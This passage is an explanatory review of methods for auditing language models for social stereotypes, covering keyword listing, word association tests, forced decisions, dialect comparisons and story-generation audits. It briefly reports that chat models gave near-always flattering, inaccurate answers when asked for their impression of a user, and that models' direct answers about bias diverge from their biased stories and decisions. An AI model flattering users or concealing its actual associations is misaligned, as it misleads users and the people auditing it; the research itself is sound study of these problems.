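Developers have since replaced all three models, and newer ones may have different stereotypes. *Safe but scripted* (Lai, 2026) collected 120 texts about couples from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 and found no overt bias, such as treating a same-sex relationship as less serious. But the models tended to portray partners in female couples as each other's emotional refuge and partners in male couples as building a future together. Hardship was not the main theme for either group. Lai's prompts concerned everyday romance, so the task as well as the models could explain the difference from the earlier results.

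### Labels and speakers

Some of the keywords may reflect the meaning of the label more than a stereotype. "Fluid" and "androgyny", for example, are close to what many people understand by "nonbinary". Ostrow and Lopez tried alternative labels on the models, such as "straight" for "heterosexual" and "gender fluid" for "nonbinary", and got similar answers. They did not test these labels on people, who may react differently to a clinical word and an everyday one.

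The labels also overlap. Lesbians are women, but respondents who described "women" probably did not have lesbians in mind, since they called women caring and lesbians manly. "Bisexual people" covers men and women, and the stereotypes of bisexual men and bisexual women may differ. If so, respondents who answered "promiscuous" and those who answered "indecisive" could have been thinking of different people.

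Keywords are also hard to interpret because the same word can be an insult or a plain description, depending on who uses it. Some lesbians call themselves butch with pride, while others hear the word as abuse. "Flamboyant" can be admiring or contemptuous. Asking for society's view adds to the difficulty, because a respondent who writes "butch" may be repeating an insult they reject. The survey also did not record respondents' sexual orientation, which might have helped to interpret the word.

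Language models that score keywords may misjudge LGBTQ+ slang. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (2025) found that such slang drew more negative emotions from language models. A model that scored "butch" as negative might therefore be wrong about respondents who used it to describe themselves. Researchers could reduce such errors by asking respondents to rate how positive or negative they meant each keyword to be, and by recruiting enough members of each minority to compare their answers with everyone else's.

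## Whose view a model's keywords express

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model what most Americans think of welfare recipients, and the model lists "lazy". The answer may accurately report a common prejudice. The same model might then assess a welfare recipient's job application fairly, or it might mark the applicant down. Its keyword list could be the same in either case, so the list can't show whether the model also applies the stereotype in other tasks.

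Keyword lists from people can also express either their own views or a stereotype they know from their culture. In Devine's study, more and less prejudiced students listed much the same cultural stereotype, and differed only when she asked for their own thoughts.

A model's stereotypes of a group can differ widely depending on whether the group is named or only implied by dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared the adjectives that models associated with African Americans when the group was named (overt stereotypes) and with speakers of African American English (covert stereotypes). The overt stereotypes were more positive than people's and most resembled recent human stereotypes, which are the most favourable on record. The covert stereotypes most resembled human stereotypes from the 1930s, the least favourable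 on record. Keyword listing names the group, so it is closer to the overt measure.

Giskard describes a similar gap. Well-known bias tests mostly involve recognising stereotypes or completing set sentences, and recent models do so well on them that the tests hardly distinguish one model from another. Yet harmful associations still appear in the stories these models write.

### Why researchers ask about society

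Nicolas and Caliskan ask for society's view of a group because the answers can be compared with human surveys, ChatGPT gives fewer warnings, and cultural stereotypes predict bias and discriminatory intentions in people. This wording also suits a model, which learns from text by many writers.

These reasons are good if an auditor wants to know which stereotypes a model has picked up, but weaker if the auditor wants evidence that the model is biased. Cultural stereotypes predict discrimination by people, but it doesn't follow that a model's account of those stereotypes predicts discrimination by the model.

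The request also involves a second group, the Americans whose opinions the model has to predict. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) treats a model's answers to ordinary survey questions as the opinions the model states. When the prompt asks how someone from a particular country would respond, the paper uses the change in the answers to look for stereotypes about people from that country. By the same reasoning, a harsh keyword list for Muslims could come from the model's negative associations with Muslims, or from its association of Americans with prejudice against Muslims.

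Nicolas and Caliskan's ratings have the same ambiguity. The researchers describe ChatGPT's rating of each group as the model's "internal" evaluation, but they asked it how American society views the group. When keywords predict these ratings, the result may only show that two reports about society agree.

One comparison in the same study fits that reading. The direction of ChatGPT's Warmth and Competence keywords explained 14% of the variation in its own ratings and 17% of the variation in Americans' ratings. With shares and interactions added, both figures rose to 32%. If ChatGPT's ratings expressed an attitude of its own, one might expect its keywords to predict those ratings better than they predict Americans' ratings. But if one set of ratings is noisier than the other, that could hide such an advantage.

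People rate groups differently when asked for society's view than when asked for their own. Kotzur, Veit and colleagues (2020), in *Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not*, compared the two instructions in three experiments with 301, 126 and 1,221 participants. Ratings were more negative when participants gave society's view, but only on a dimension where the group already had a poor reputation. For a group seen as warm but incompetent, for example, asking for society's view should lower the Competence rating but not change the Warmth rating. The data met the statistical requirements for only some of the planned comparisons. Kotzur and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to measure the shared stereotype could ask people for their personal views and average them.

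The difference in wording affects how to interpret the finding that chat models describe groups more positively than people do. Nicolas and colleagues asked people what came to mind, whereas the models were asked for the view of most Americans. If asking for society's view makes a model's answers harsher, as it did for some of people's ratings, the models' words were more positive despite the wording. Asking people and models the same question might then show an even larger gap.

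### Personal and cultural prompts

In the 2025 version of the taxonomy study, Nicolas and Caliskan compared cultural prompts with personal ones, which ask for the model's own view. The two produced highly overlapping sets of dimensions, although some prompts changed how often particular dimensions appeared. The overlap may suggest that it makes little difference whose view the researcher requests.

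Comparing the dimensions of a model's cultural and personal keywords does not show whether its personal answers repeat the stereotypes it attributes to society, because a dimension is only a topic. Suppose a model's cultural list for a group is "dishonest, unintelligent, poor" and its personal list is "honest, smart, poor". Both lists have one word each on Morality, Ability and Status, so they cover the same dimensions in the same proportions, but they contradict each other on Morality and Ability. Researchers also need to compare the direction of the words for each group, meaning whether each word is high or low on its dimension.

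Even if a model's personal and cultural lists were identical, there would be two possible explanations. The model might itself apply to each group the words it attributes to society, or it might draw on the same associations whichever list the prompt asks for. In the second case, "you believe" has little effect and the personal list only repeats the cultural one.

A difference between the lists would also be ambiguous. Developers train chat models to avoid insulting groups, and this training should have the most effect when a model is asked for its own opinion. A kinder personal list may therefore show only that the training works on direct questions. The dialect study found covert stereotypes, so the training may not work elsewhere.

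The conclusions of the *PNAS Nexus* study held when the prompt no longer mentioned Americans, but this does not show that the two prompts produced similar lists. The main conclusion was that direction and representativeness are separate properties, which could be true of both sets of lists even if they described the same groups quite differently.

The change in frequencies matters more for audits than the overlap in topics, because representativeness is a frequency. If an audit finds that 30% of a group's keywords concern Competence, it has shown this only for the prompt it used. Researchers who want to call the figure a property of the model should show that it stays about the same with a personal prompt.

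Asking a model for its own view may not reveal a single, stable one. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, models' social-class ratings changed when the prompt told them to answer as a member of the group that uses Straattaal. A chat model can answer in many roles, and its developers chose the default one.

### One model and many people

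A human survey combines answers from many people who disagree, while a model's keywords come from one system. Averaging the survey answers can hide that disagreement, as Koch and colleagues found for Warmth.

The most common keywords can hide a difference in variety in the same way. Imagine that 100 people each give one word about nurses, and that a researcher runs the same request 100 times on a model at a temperature above 0:

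| Keyword | 100 people | 100 runs of one model |
|---|---|---|
| caring | 24 | 70 |
| skilled | 16 | 20 |
| tired | 12 | 10 |
| 24 other words | 2 each | 0 |

The people and the model have the same top three words in the same order, so a comparison of top words would find perfect agreement. But nearly half of the people gave a word that the model never produced. Two answers drawn at random match about 11% of the time for the people and 54% for the model.

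Shannon entropy summarises this variety in one number. It is the sum, over all the words, of each word's share *p* multiplied by log₂(1/*p*). Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same, and it rises as the number of different words grows and as answers are spread more evenly among them. In this example it is about 4.0 for the people, equivalent to about 16 equally common words, and 1.2 for the model, equivalent to slightly more than two.

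A higher temperature would raise the model's entropy, perhaps to the human level. But the researcher would then have chosen the amount of variety, and the model's rarer words might still not be the ones people use. Variety among people has causes that researchers can study, such as differences in status and beliefs, which affect how warm a group seems to each person. Repeated runs of a model do not differ in these ways.

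Disagreement among people may also help explain why ChatGPT's keywords matched people's less well on the direction of Warmth (a correlation of 0.35) than on the direction of Competence (0.50). When people disagree, an average over about 11 of them is less reliable, and no model can match it closely. Society's view of a group's Warmth may be less definite than its view of the group's Competence.

Language models can describe groups with more variety than some human sources do. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) collected more than 30,000 descriptions of 240 Chinese social groups from the language models Ernie and Qwen and the search engine Baidu. The models' descriptions were much more varied than Baidu's search suggestions, which draw on people's queries. But a search engine shows only a few suggestions, which leave out most of the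 variety in those queries. The models also repeated many words across groups of the same kind. A survey in which many people describe the same groups would be a better benchmark.

### How people and models interpreted ambiguous images

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg compared variety more directly. They used four Rorschach inkblots and eight works of abstract art, chosen because they had no obvious meaning. For each picture, people and models named three objects, three concepts and one feeling. They either gave their own interpretation or predicted how members of a group would interpret the picture.

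The researchers asked 300 people for their own interpretations of four of the pictures. They then ran five surveys of 300 people each, one for each pair of groups: Republicans and Democrats, men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people. Each participant predicted both groups' answers for two pictures.

The models were GPT-4o mini and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The researchers sent each prompt 80 times, 20 at each of four temperatures between 0.3 and 1. At every temperature, people's answers had higher entropy than either model's for every pair of groups, both in their own interpretations and in their predictions.

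To measure how distinct the groups were, Zhao and colleagues gave each set of seven words to a language model and asked which of the two groups it probably came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy with GPT-4o mini as the classifier:

| | Politics | Gender | Personality | City or country | Morning or night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, own answers | 49% | 54% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
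| People, predictions | 65% | 75% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, own answers | 51% | 51% | 77% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, predictions | 90% | 85% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2, own answers | 64% | 60% | 81% | 73% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2, predictions | 79% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 86% |

People's own interpretations were of little use for identifying their group. Their predictions exaggerated the differences between groups, and the models' predictions exaggerated them much more. With Llama as the classifier, accuracy was lower but followed the same pattern, averaging 68% over the five pairs for people's predictions, 86% for GPT-4o mini's and 84% for Llama's.

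The researchers call the human pattern "stereotype exaggeration" because people's predictions stayed fairly close in meaning to their own interpretations. They call the models' pattern "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences did not match differences in people's interpretations or in the models' own. In a map of the answers' embeddings, GPT-4o mini's predictions were often far from its first-order answers, while people's predictions were only moderately far from theirs.

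Each prompt for the models' "own" answers began with a role such as "You are a Republican", so these answers were also influenced by group labels, which affects how much the results show. The researchers describe the classifiers' accuracy on these answers as close to chance except for personality. That description fits GPT-4o mini better than Llama, for which accuracy was 73% on answers given as a city or country person.

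The people who made predictions had first read a false statement that research had found significant differences between the two groups. The researchers included it to study how such expectations influence predictions. The statement probably made people's predictions more stereotyped.

The classification method may also favour the models. A language model used as a classifier can easily recognise "party" as an extrovert's word if it has learned that stereotype, and the models that made the predictions had probably learned it too. Real differences between people that match no familiar stereotype would be harder for the classifier to detect. Using two classifiers guards against errors peculiar to one, but not against stereotypes that both share. A classifier trained on some of the human answers and tested on the rest would show more reliably whether the groups' interpretations differ.

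Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers lacked variety only because the prompts contained so little about each person. They gave GPT-4o mini a participant's real answers to three pictures and asked it to predict that person's answers to the fourth. The predictions varied more than the role-based answers but still less than people's answers, which supports the claim that the models lack variety. The researchers put the participant's answers in the prompt without training the model further, although the abstract calls this fine-tuning. The test does not support the abstract's conclusion that the models went on hallucinating stereotypes, because it covered only individual interpretations, not predictions about groups, and GPT-4o mini correctly showed little difference between groups in those interpretations.

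### What the images can show about keyword lists

Ambiguous images are useful because a model can't rely much on text about what Republicans see in a particular painting. This is less certain for the inkblots, because people have published common answers to the standard Rorschach cards, such as "bat". By contrast, training text contains a great deal about nurses and bankers, and Zhao and colleagues expect models to predict people better when meanings are well established. Their results therefore do not show that a model's keywords for nurses are invented, and ChatGPT's moderate agreement with people about particular groups suggests that they are not.

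The groups also have different roles in the two tasks. In the image study, Republicans look at the picture, whereas in a keyword audit, nurses are the people described and the model predicts how "most Americans" see them. Exaggerated differences between Republicans' and Democrats' interpretations therefore do not imply exaggerated differences between descriptions of nurses and bankers. They are more relevant to an audit of how Republicans and Democrats each describe immigrants, because the model then has to predict the views of two groups.

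The finding on variety probably applies more widely, since it held for both kinds of task. It casts doubt on whether repeated runs can replace a sample of respondents, though both models were small and much more capable ones now exist. Listing keywords for a new or rarely discussed group may be more like the image task, because the model has less text about the group to draw on. Researchers could test this by comparing models with people on groups that differ in how much has been written about them.

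### Stereotype research in the training text

Models may also have learned stereotypes from stereotype research. ChatGPT's training text included books, Wikipedia and many web pages, and findings about stereotypes appear in all three. W. W. Norton's textbook page *The Stereotype Content Model* teaches the two main dimensions and the emotions that go with them. A request for the characteristics "most Americans" see in elderly people resembles a survey question, so a model could reproduce a textbook's answer.

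If a model's keywords agree with a survey because the model learned from similar surveys, the agreement is not independent evidence about what people think. This would matter little to an auditor who only wants to know what a model produces, but more to researchers who use models to study human culture.

None of the keyword audits tested this directly. Zhao and colleagues raised the general problem of leakage, where a model's test material is already in its training text, and chose unfamiliar images partly to avoid it. But these images removed the influence of ordinary cultural associations as well as that of published research, so the study cannot separate the two.

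*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* covers seven groups, including nonbinary people, who were not among the 87 groups in the 2022 surveys by Nicolas and colleagues. The models therefore could not have copied their ratings of nonbinary people from those surveys. People rated this group lowest of the seven on Competence, and all three models placed it lowest or second lowest. The models could still have learned this from other research or from what people write about related groups, and a single group is weak evidence.

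The topics of the keywords give mixed evidence. A model that mainly repeated this research should use more words about Warmth and Competence than people do. In the audits across 87 groups, the shares of the four parts of these dimensions added up to about 63% for people, 64% for Mixtral, 70% for ChatGPT and 80% for the base version of Llama 3. Two of the three models fit the prediction, but differences in prompts and list length could also explain the higher totals.

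A better test would be to compare models trained before and after a large set of human keywords was published, and check whether the newer ones agree with it unusually well. Newer models might just be better at the task, so researchers would also need an unpublished set of human keywords for comparison. If a model's training text is public, they could also train a small model on that text with and without the stereotype research, and see whether the keywords change.

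## Whether keywords predict what models write and decide

Most people use language models for tasks such as writing a bedtime story, summarising a job application or getting advice about a tenant, and never ask about stereotypes. An audit based on keyword listing is most useful if a group's keywords predict how the model will treat that group in such tasks. A model that lists colder words for one group than for another would then also write colder characters from the first group, or favour the second more often in its recommendations.

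Predicting what a model writes and decides from the keywords it lists is a harder test than predicting its answer to another direct question. If a model lists "lazy" for a group and then rates the group poorly, this shows only that its answers are consistent when it is asked about the group directly.

### Ratings by the same model

In the taxonomy preprint by Nicolas and Caliskan, keywords predicted a model's own ratings of the groups better when the researchers scored every dimension separately, especially for ChatGPT. Morality was the dimension most closely related to the ratings in ChatGPT and Llama 3, and in Mixtral, it ranked just behind Ability.

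But a model that had learned a lot about American opinion and never acted on it would still pass this test, because both prompts are about what Americans think. ChatGPT's keywords also predicted Americans' own ratings. The keywords' valence explained 55% of the variation in those ratings, and adding the share of each dimension raised this to 62%.

Researchers can also measure associations without asking the model for an opinion. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, gave models an unfinished sentence that began "These words are associated:", followed by a target word and "and". They recorded the probability the model gave to each word on a fixed list as the next word, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared two groups by taking the difference between their scores. This largely cancels out differences in how common the words are, a problem that had made Ostrow's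 probability test on Llama inconclusive.

The scores correlated at 0.73 with the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct's ratings of how pleasant 399 words were. However, few of the words concerned social groups, and the ratings were again answers to a direct question. Hodel and colleagues write that no earlier measure of this kind for generative models had shown a strong relationship with associations in generated text. A measured association may therefore have little influence on what a model writes.

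### Stories about the same groups

The 2025 version of the taxonomy study has the most relevant result for keyword listing. Nicolas and Caliskan report that their prompts predicted "unrelated tasks such as storytelling about the targets". *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* also found similarities between models' survey answers and their stories, but it examined only a few texts.

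Storytelling and listing keywords are different tasks, but both prompts name the group. Almost any story about a nurse will contain patients and care, and almost any list of keywords for nurses will contain "caring". Keywords could therefore predict stories even if the model had no stereotypes beyond the ordinary meaning of "nurse".

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing one model's keywords against another model's stories. If Mixtral's keywords predict Mixtral's stories better than ChatGPT's keywords do, the lists contain information about that model. If all the lists predict the stories equally well, an auditor could learn as much from a survey of people.

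The strength of the prediction also matters. A correlation of 0.3 across 87 groups would be statistically significant evidence that keywords and stories are related. But it would leave 91% of the variation between groups unexplained, so an auditor could not use keywords to judge how the model writes about one group, such as Muslims.

### Word associations and decisions

Bai and colleagues first ran GPT-4 on existing tests for bias, and it did well. When a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. It also wrote texts of similar sentiment about different groups and treated groups almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

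They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "boy" and "girl", and told it to write one label after each word. In one example with 14 school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of the seven sciences and "girl" after five of the seven humanities, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even split scores 0, a fully stereotypical answer scores 1, and a full reversal scores −1. In another example, GPT-4 scored 1 by writing "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

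Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family for 21 stereotypes, using 33,600 prompts. The models showed a significant bias on 19 of the stereotypes. One of these biases was in favour of gay people, and the models showed no significant bias for Asian or Hispanic names. Larger models tended to be more biased.

For the decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each of them to one of two options. In one prompt, a married couple, Julia and Ben, were to lead one workshop on weddings and another on management, and GPT-4 tended to choose Ben for management. When the options were executive and secretary jobs, it tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. The decisions were biased for 19 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations. Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but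 none of the word association prompts.

The researchers had GPT-4 complete both tests in a single prompt so they could link the results. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high. If GPT-4 decided against that group half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 60% of the time at a score of 0.43 and about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

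Two features of the design probably strengthen this link. GPT-4 generated its decisions from text that already contained its word associations, so the associations may have influenced the decisions directly. The decisions also resembled the association test. In one prompt, a Black and a White child in a drawing competition had to draw either "painful" or "joyful", both words from the test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may make the decisions less realistic, but they also see it as a reason to design bias tests that closely resemble the decisions of interest. Their result is little evidence of whether word associations predict how a model marks an essay.

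Forced choices also make small preferences look large. With two people and two jobs, a slight preference can settle every case. When the researchers described one person at a time and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 was less biased. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Forced choices are a good model of a company that ranks applicants against one another, rather than one that checks whether each applicant meets a fixed standard.

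Bai and colleagues supplied the words, so their test relies on recognition rather than recall, as those terms are used for human surveys. They did not collect keyword lists, so their results do not show that such lists fail to predict decisions. But because GPT-4 did well on the existing tests, a polite answer to an open question is weak evidence of fair decisions.

### Newer models and reasoning

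All eight of those models are now several generations old. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test on newer ones, with and without a passage of reasoning before the answer:

| Average association score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
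| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the newer models were still clearly biased. Reasoning reduced the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models by more than two thirds, but made no significant difference to the other two. The OpenAI comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. Apsel and Jones chose the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, so these averages do not describe stereotypes in general.

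The researchers also tested words that are neutral in meaning but usually occur in good or bad contexts, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may instead help the models detect familiar stereotypes and correct for them. This would fit the results for individual topics. Scores fell most for the association between race and guilt, and hardly at all for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

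If models score low because they recognise the stereotype, they may not score low on a task where it is harder to spot. Apsel and Jones did not include a decision test, so their results leave this open. The same concern applies to keyword prompts, which are among the easiest requests to recognise as questions about stereotypes.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found a similar gap between direct and indirect questions in seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. None showed bias when asked about it explicitly, but in the word association test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

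### When the prompt does not name the group

A keyword prompt has to name its target, but in ordinary use a model often has only indirect signs of who someone is, such as dialect. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues studied dialect by adapting the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear the same content in two language varieties and judge the speakers. They gave models equivalent content in African American English and standard American English, and compared adjectives from the tradition of Katz and Braly's checklist.

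The models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect were much less favourable than those for African Americans as a named group. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), neither making models larger nor training them on human feedback reduced this prejudice. Feedback training widened the gap, because it improved what models wrote when the prompt named the group but did not change their associations with the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor who relied on keywords for "African Americans" could therefore have concluded that feedback training was solving the problem.

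*Dialect vs Demographics* also describes a possible cause. During chat training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers. Other researchers have found that reward models tend to give higher scores to White mainstream English and are on average 4% less accurate on African American English.

The models in the 2024 study are old too, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. The models rated texts in both dialects:

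| Lower rating for African American English | Models with a lower rating | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Education of the speaker | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Suitability for hiring | 19 of 19 | 14 |
| Intelligence | 16 of 19 | 11 |
| Self-discipline | 16 of 19 | 9 |

The first row is the weakest evidence of prejudice against people. A model might rate a text's tone as less professional only because many employers would. The ratings for intelligence and self-discipline are harder to defend, since dialect is not evidence of either. They also vary more across models. The hiring ratings are the closest to a decision, but a model that rates a text lower may not reject the applicant when it also has a full CV.

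A model can also form an impression of the person using it. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested whether three small chat models could report such impressions. They had each model write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then showed it those messages and asked whether the writer was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

When the user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models' answers matched the original traits only 48% to 57% of the time, which is close to guessing, and were nearly always flattering. When asked about a text's author, the models were correct 60% to 81% of the time. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a text. These classifiers identified warmth correctly 80% to 90% of the time and competence 75% to 85%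 of the time. The impressions they detected predicted the quality of the model's response and how much it hedged.

The classifiers may have detected the tone of the message rather than a judgment about the person. A message like "what's the point of even talking to you" sounds cold to anyone, and a model might reasonably answer it differently. Still, in this study a model's answer to a direct question left out information that was present in the model and related to its behaviour. Keywords are also answers to a direct question, so they could leave out such information too.

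### Associations across many stories

StereoTales analyses what models add to a story without being asked, instead of questioning them directly. In each prompt, Giskard fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. With 79 possible attribute values, each model wrote 2,844 stories of about 200 words in each of the ten languages. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. Three other language models then recorded the character's age, religion, education and 16 further attributes from each story.

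Giskard looked for attributes that occurred together unusually often. It measured this with lift, which is an attribute's share of one group of characters divided by its share of all characters. If 4% of a model's characters are Jewish but 14% of its high-income characters are, the lift is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5. Giskard used a minimum lift of 2.

A panel of 247 people in the UK rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight raters per association. Of the 784 associations found with all languages pooled, Giskard classed 118 (15%) as harmful because their median rating was at least 4 out of 5. The total of 1,580 also includes associations that appeared only when Giskard analysed the languages separately.

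All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and more capable models did no better. Every model tended to give nonbinary characters jobs in the arts. In 12 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were Jewish 8.8 times as often as characters overall. In the comparison by Fraser and colleagues, this stereotype did not appear among the main topics in people's keywords about bankers. This is the clearest case of a stereotype that a story audit can detect and keyword listing can miss.

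Direct questions were again a poor guide to what the models wrote. Claude Opus scored 99.7% on a well-known test that asks models about stereotypes. When Giskard had the models rate the associations for harm, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. Yet every model rated some of the associations it had produced as harmful.

The counts of harmful associations are less exact than they look. A median rating of 4 does not require much agreement among raters. The link between living in the countryside and being retired counted as harmful with an average rating of only 2.9, which could mean that five raters chose 4 and three chose 1. British raters may miss what is offensive in Hindi or Arabic, and about half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. The software that read the stories may also have made errors. For one model, the lift between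 being a child and being "asexual" was about 117, perhaps because the stories about children did not mention attraction.

Requiring a lift of at least 2 also excludes some stereotypes. About 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women. Even if every secretary in its stories were a woman, the lift would be only 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67, so the association would not count. This may be one reason the link from office support jobs to women appeared in only 6 of the 23 models.

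### Keyword listing compared with other audits

The methods differ in what the researcher supplies, which largely determines what each can find:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it can find | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword listing | a group's name | any characteristic that fits in a word or two | words the model avoids when asked openly |
| Word association | two labels and a list of words | which label the model prefers for each word | every topic not on the list |
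| Forced decisions | two people and two options | a tendency to give one group the worse option | decisions about one person at a time |
| Dialect comparison | the same content in two dialects | judgments of people whose group the prompt does not name | groups without a distinctive dialect |
| Story generation | one attribute of a character | attributes that often occur together | traits outside the coding scheme |

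Keyword listing has the fewest restrictions on topic. StereoTales could not have found that people see bisexual people as confused or gay men as flamboyant, because neither trait is among its 79 attribute values. StereoTales also doesn't measure Warmth or Competence. Researchers could score the same stories with stereotype dictionaries, but the dictionaries would also count words that describe the plot or other characters.

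Keyword lists also require much less text and computation. Nicolas and Caliskan's 1,366 terms produce at most about 68,000 words per model, which a dictionary can score in seconds. StereoTales needed about 5.7 million words per model, more than 80 times as many, all of which three other models had to process. The difference is hard to avoid. One keyword list that contains "greedy" is already informative, but a single story about a Jewish banker is not, because the stereotype appears only in the frequencies over hundreds of stories. Even with this much text, each attribute value has only 36 stories per model in each language, so the separate analyses can detect only strong associations.

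An auditor could therefore use keyword lists to look for topics across many groups, then test the most worrying ones by having the model write stories or make decisions. This would work well for stereotypes that a model openly attributes to society. It would miss stereotypes that chat training has removed from the lists but not from the model's other output, and the dialect studies suggest that these can be the most hostile.

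No published study seems to have compared keywords, stories and decisions for the same groups on current models. The newest model Nicolas and Caliskan tested was ChatGPT 4.5, and StereoTales did not collect keywords. A comparison would need to test whether the groups with the harshest keywords in a given model also fare worst in its stories and decisions. It would also need to test whether models with harsher keywords treat groups worse than models with milder ones, which a company choosing between models needs to know. The two answers could differ. If chat training makes every model's keywords equally polite, the keywords might still rank the groups correctly within each model but be useless for comparing models. Researchers would also need to collect keywords and decisions in separate conversations, so that a model's list of stereotypes does not influence its decisions.
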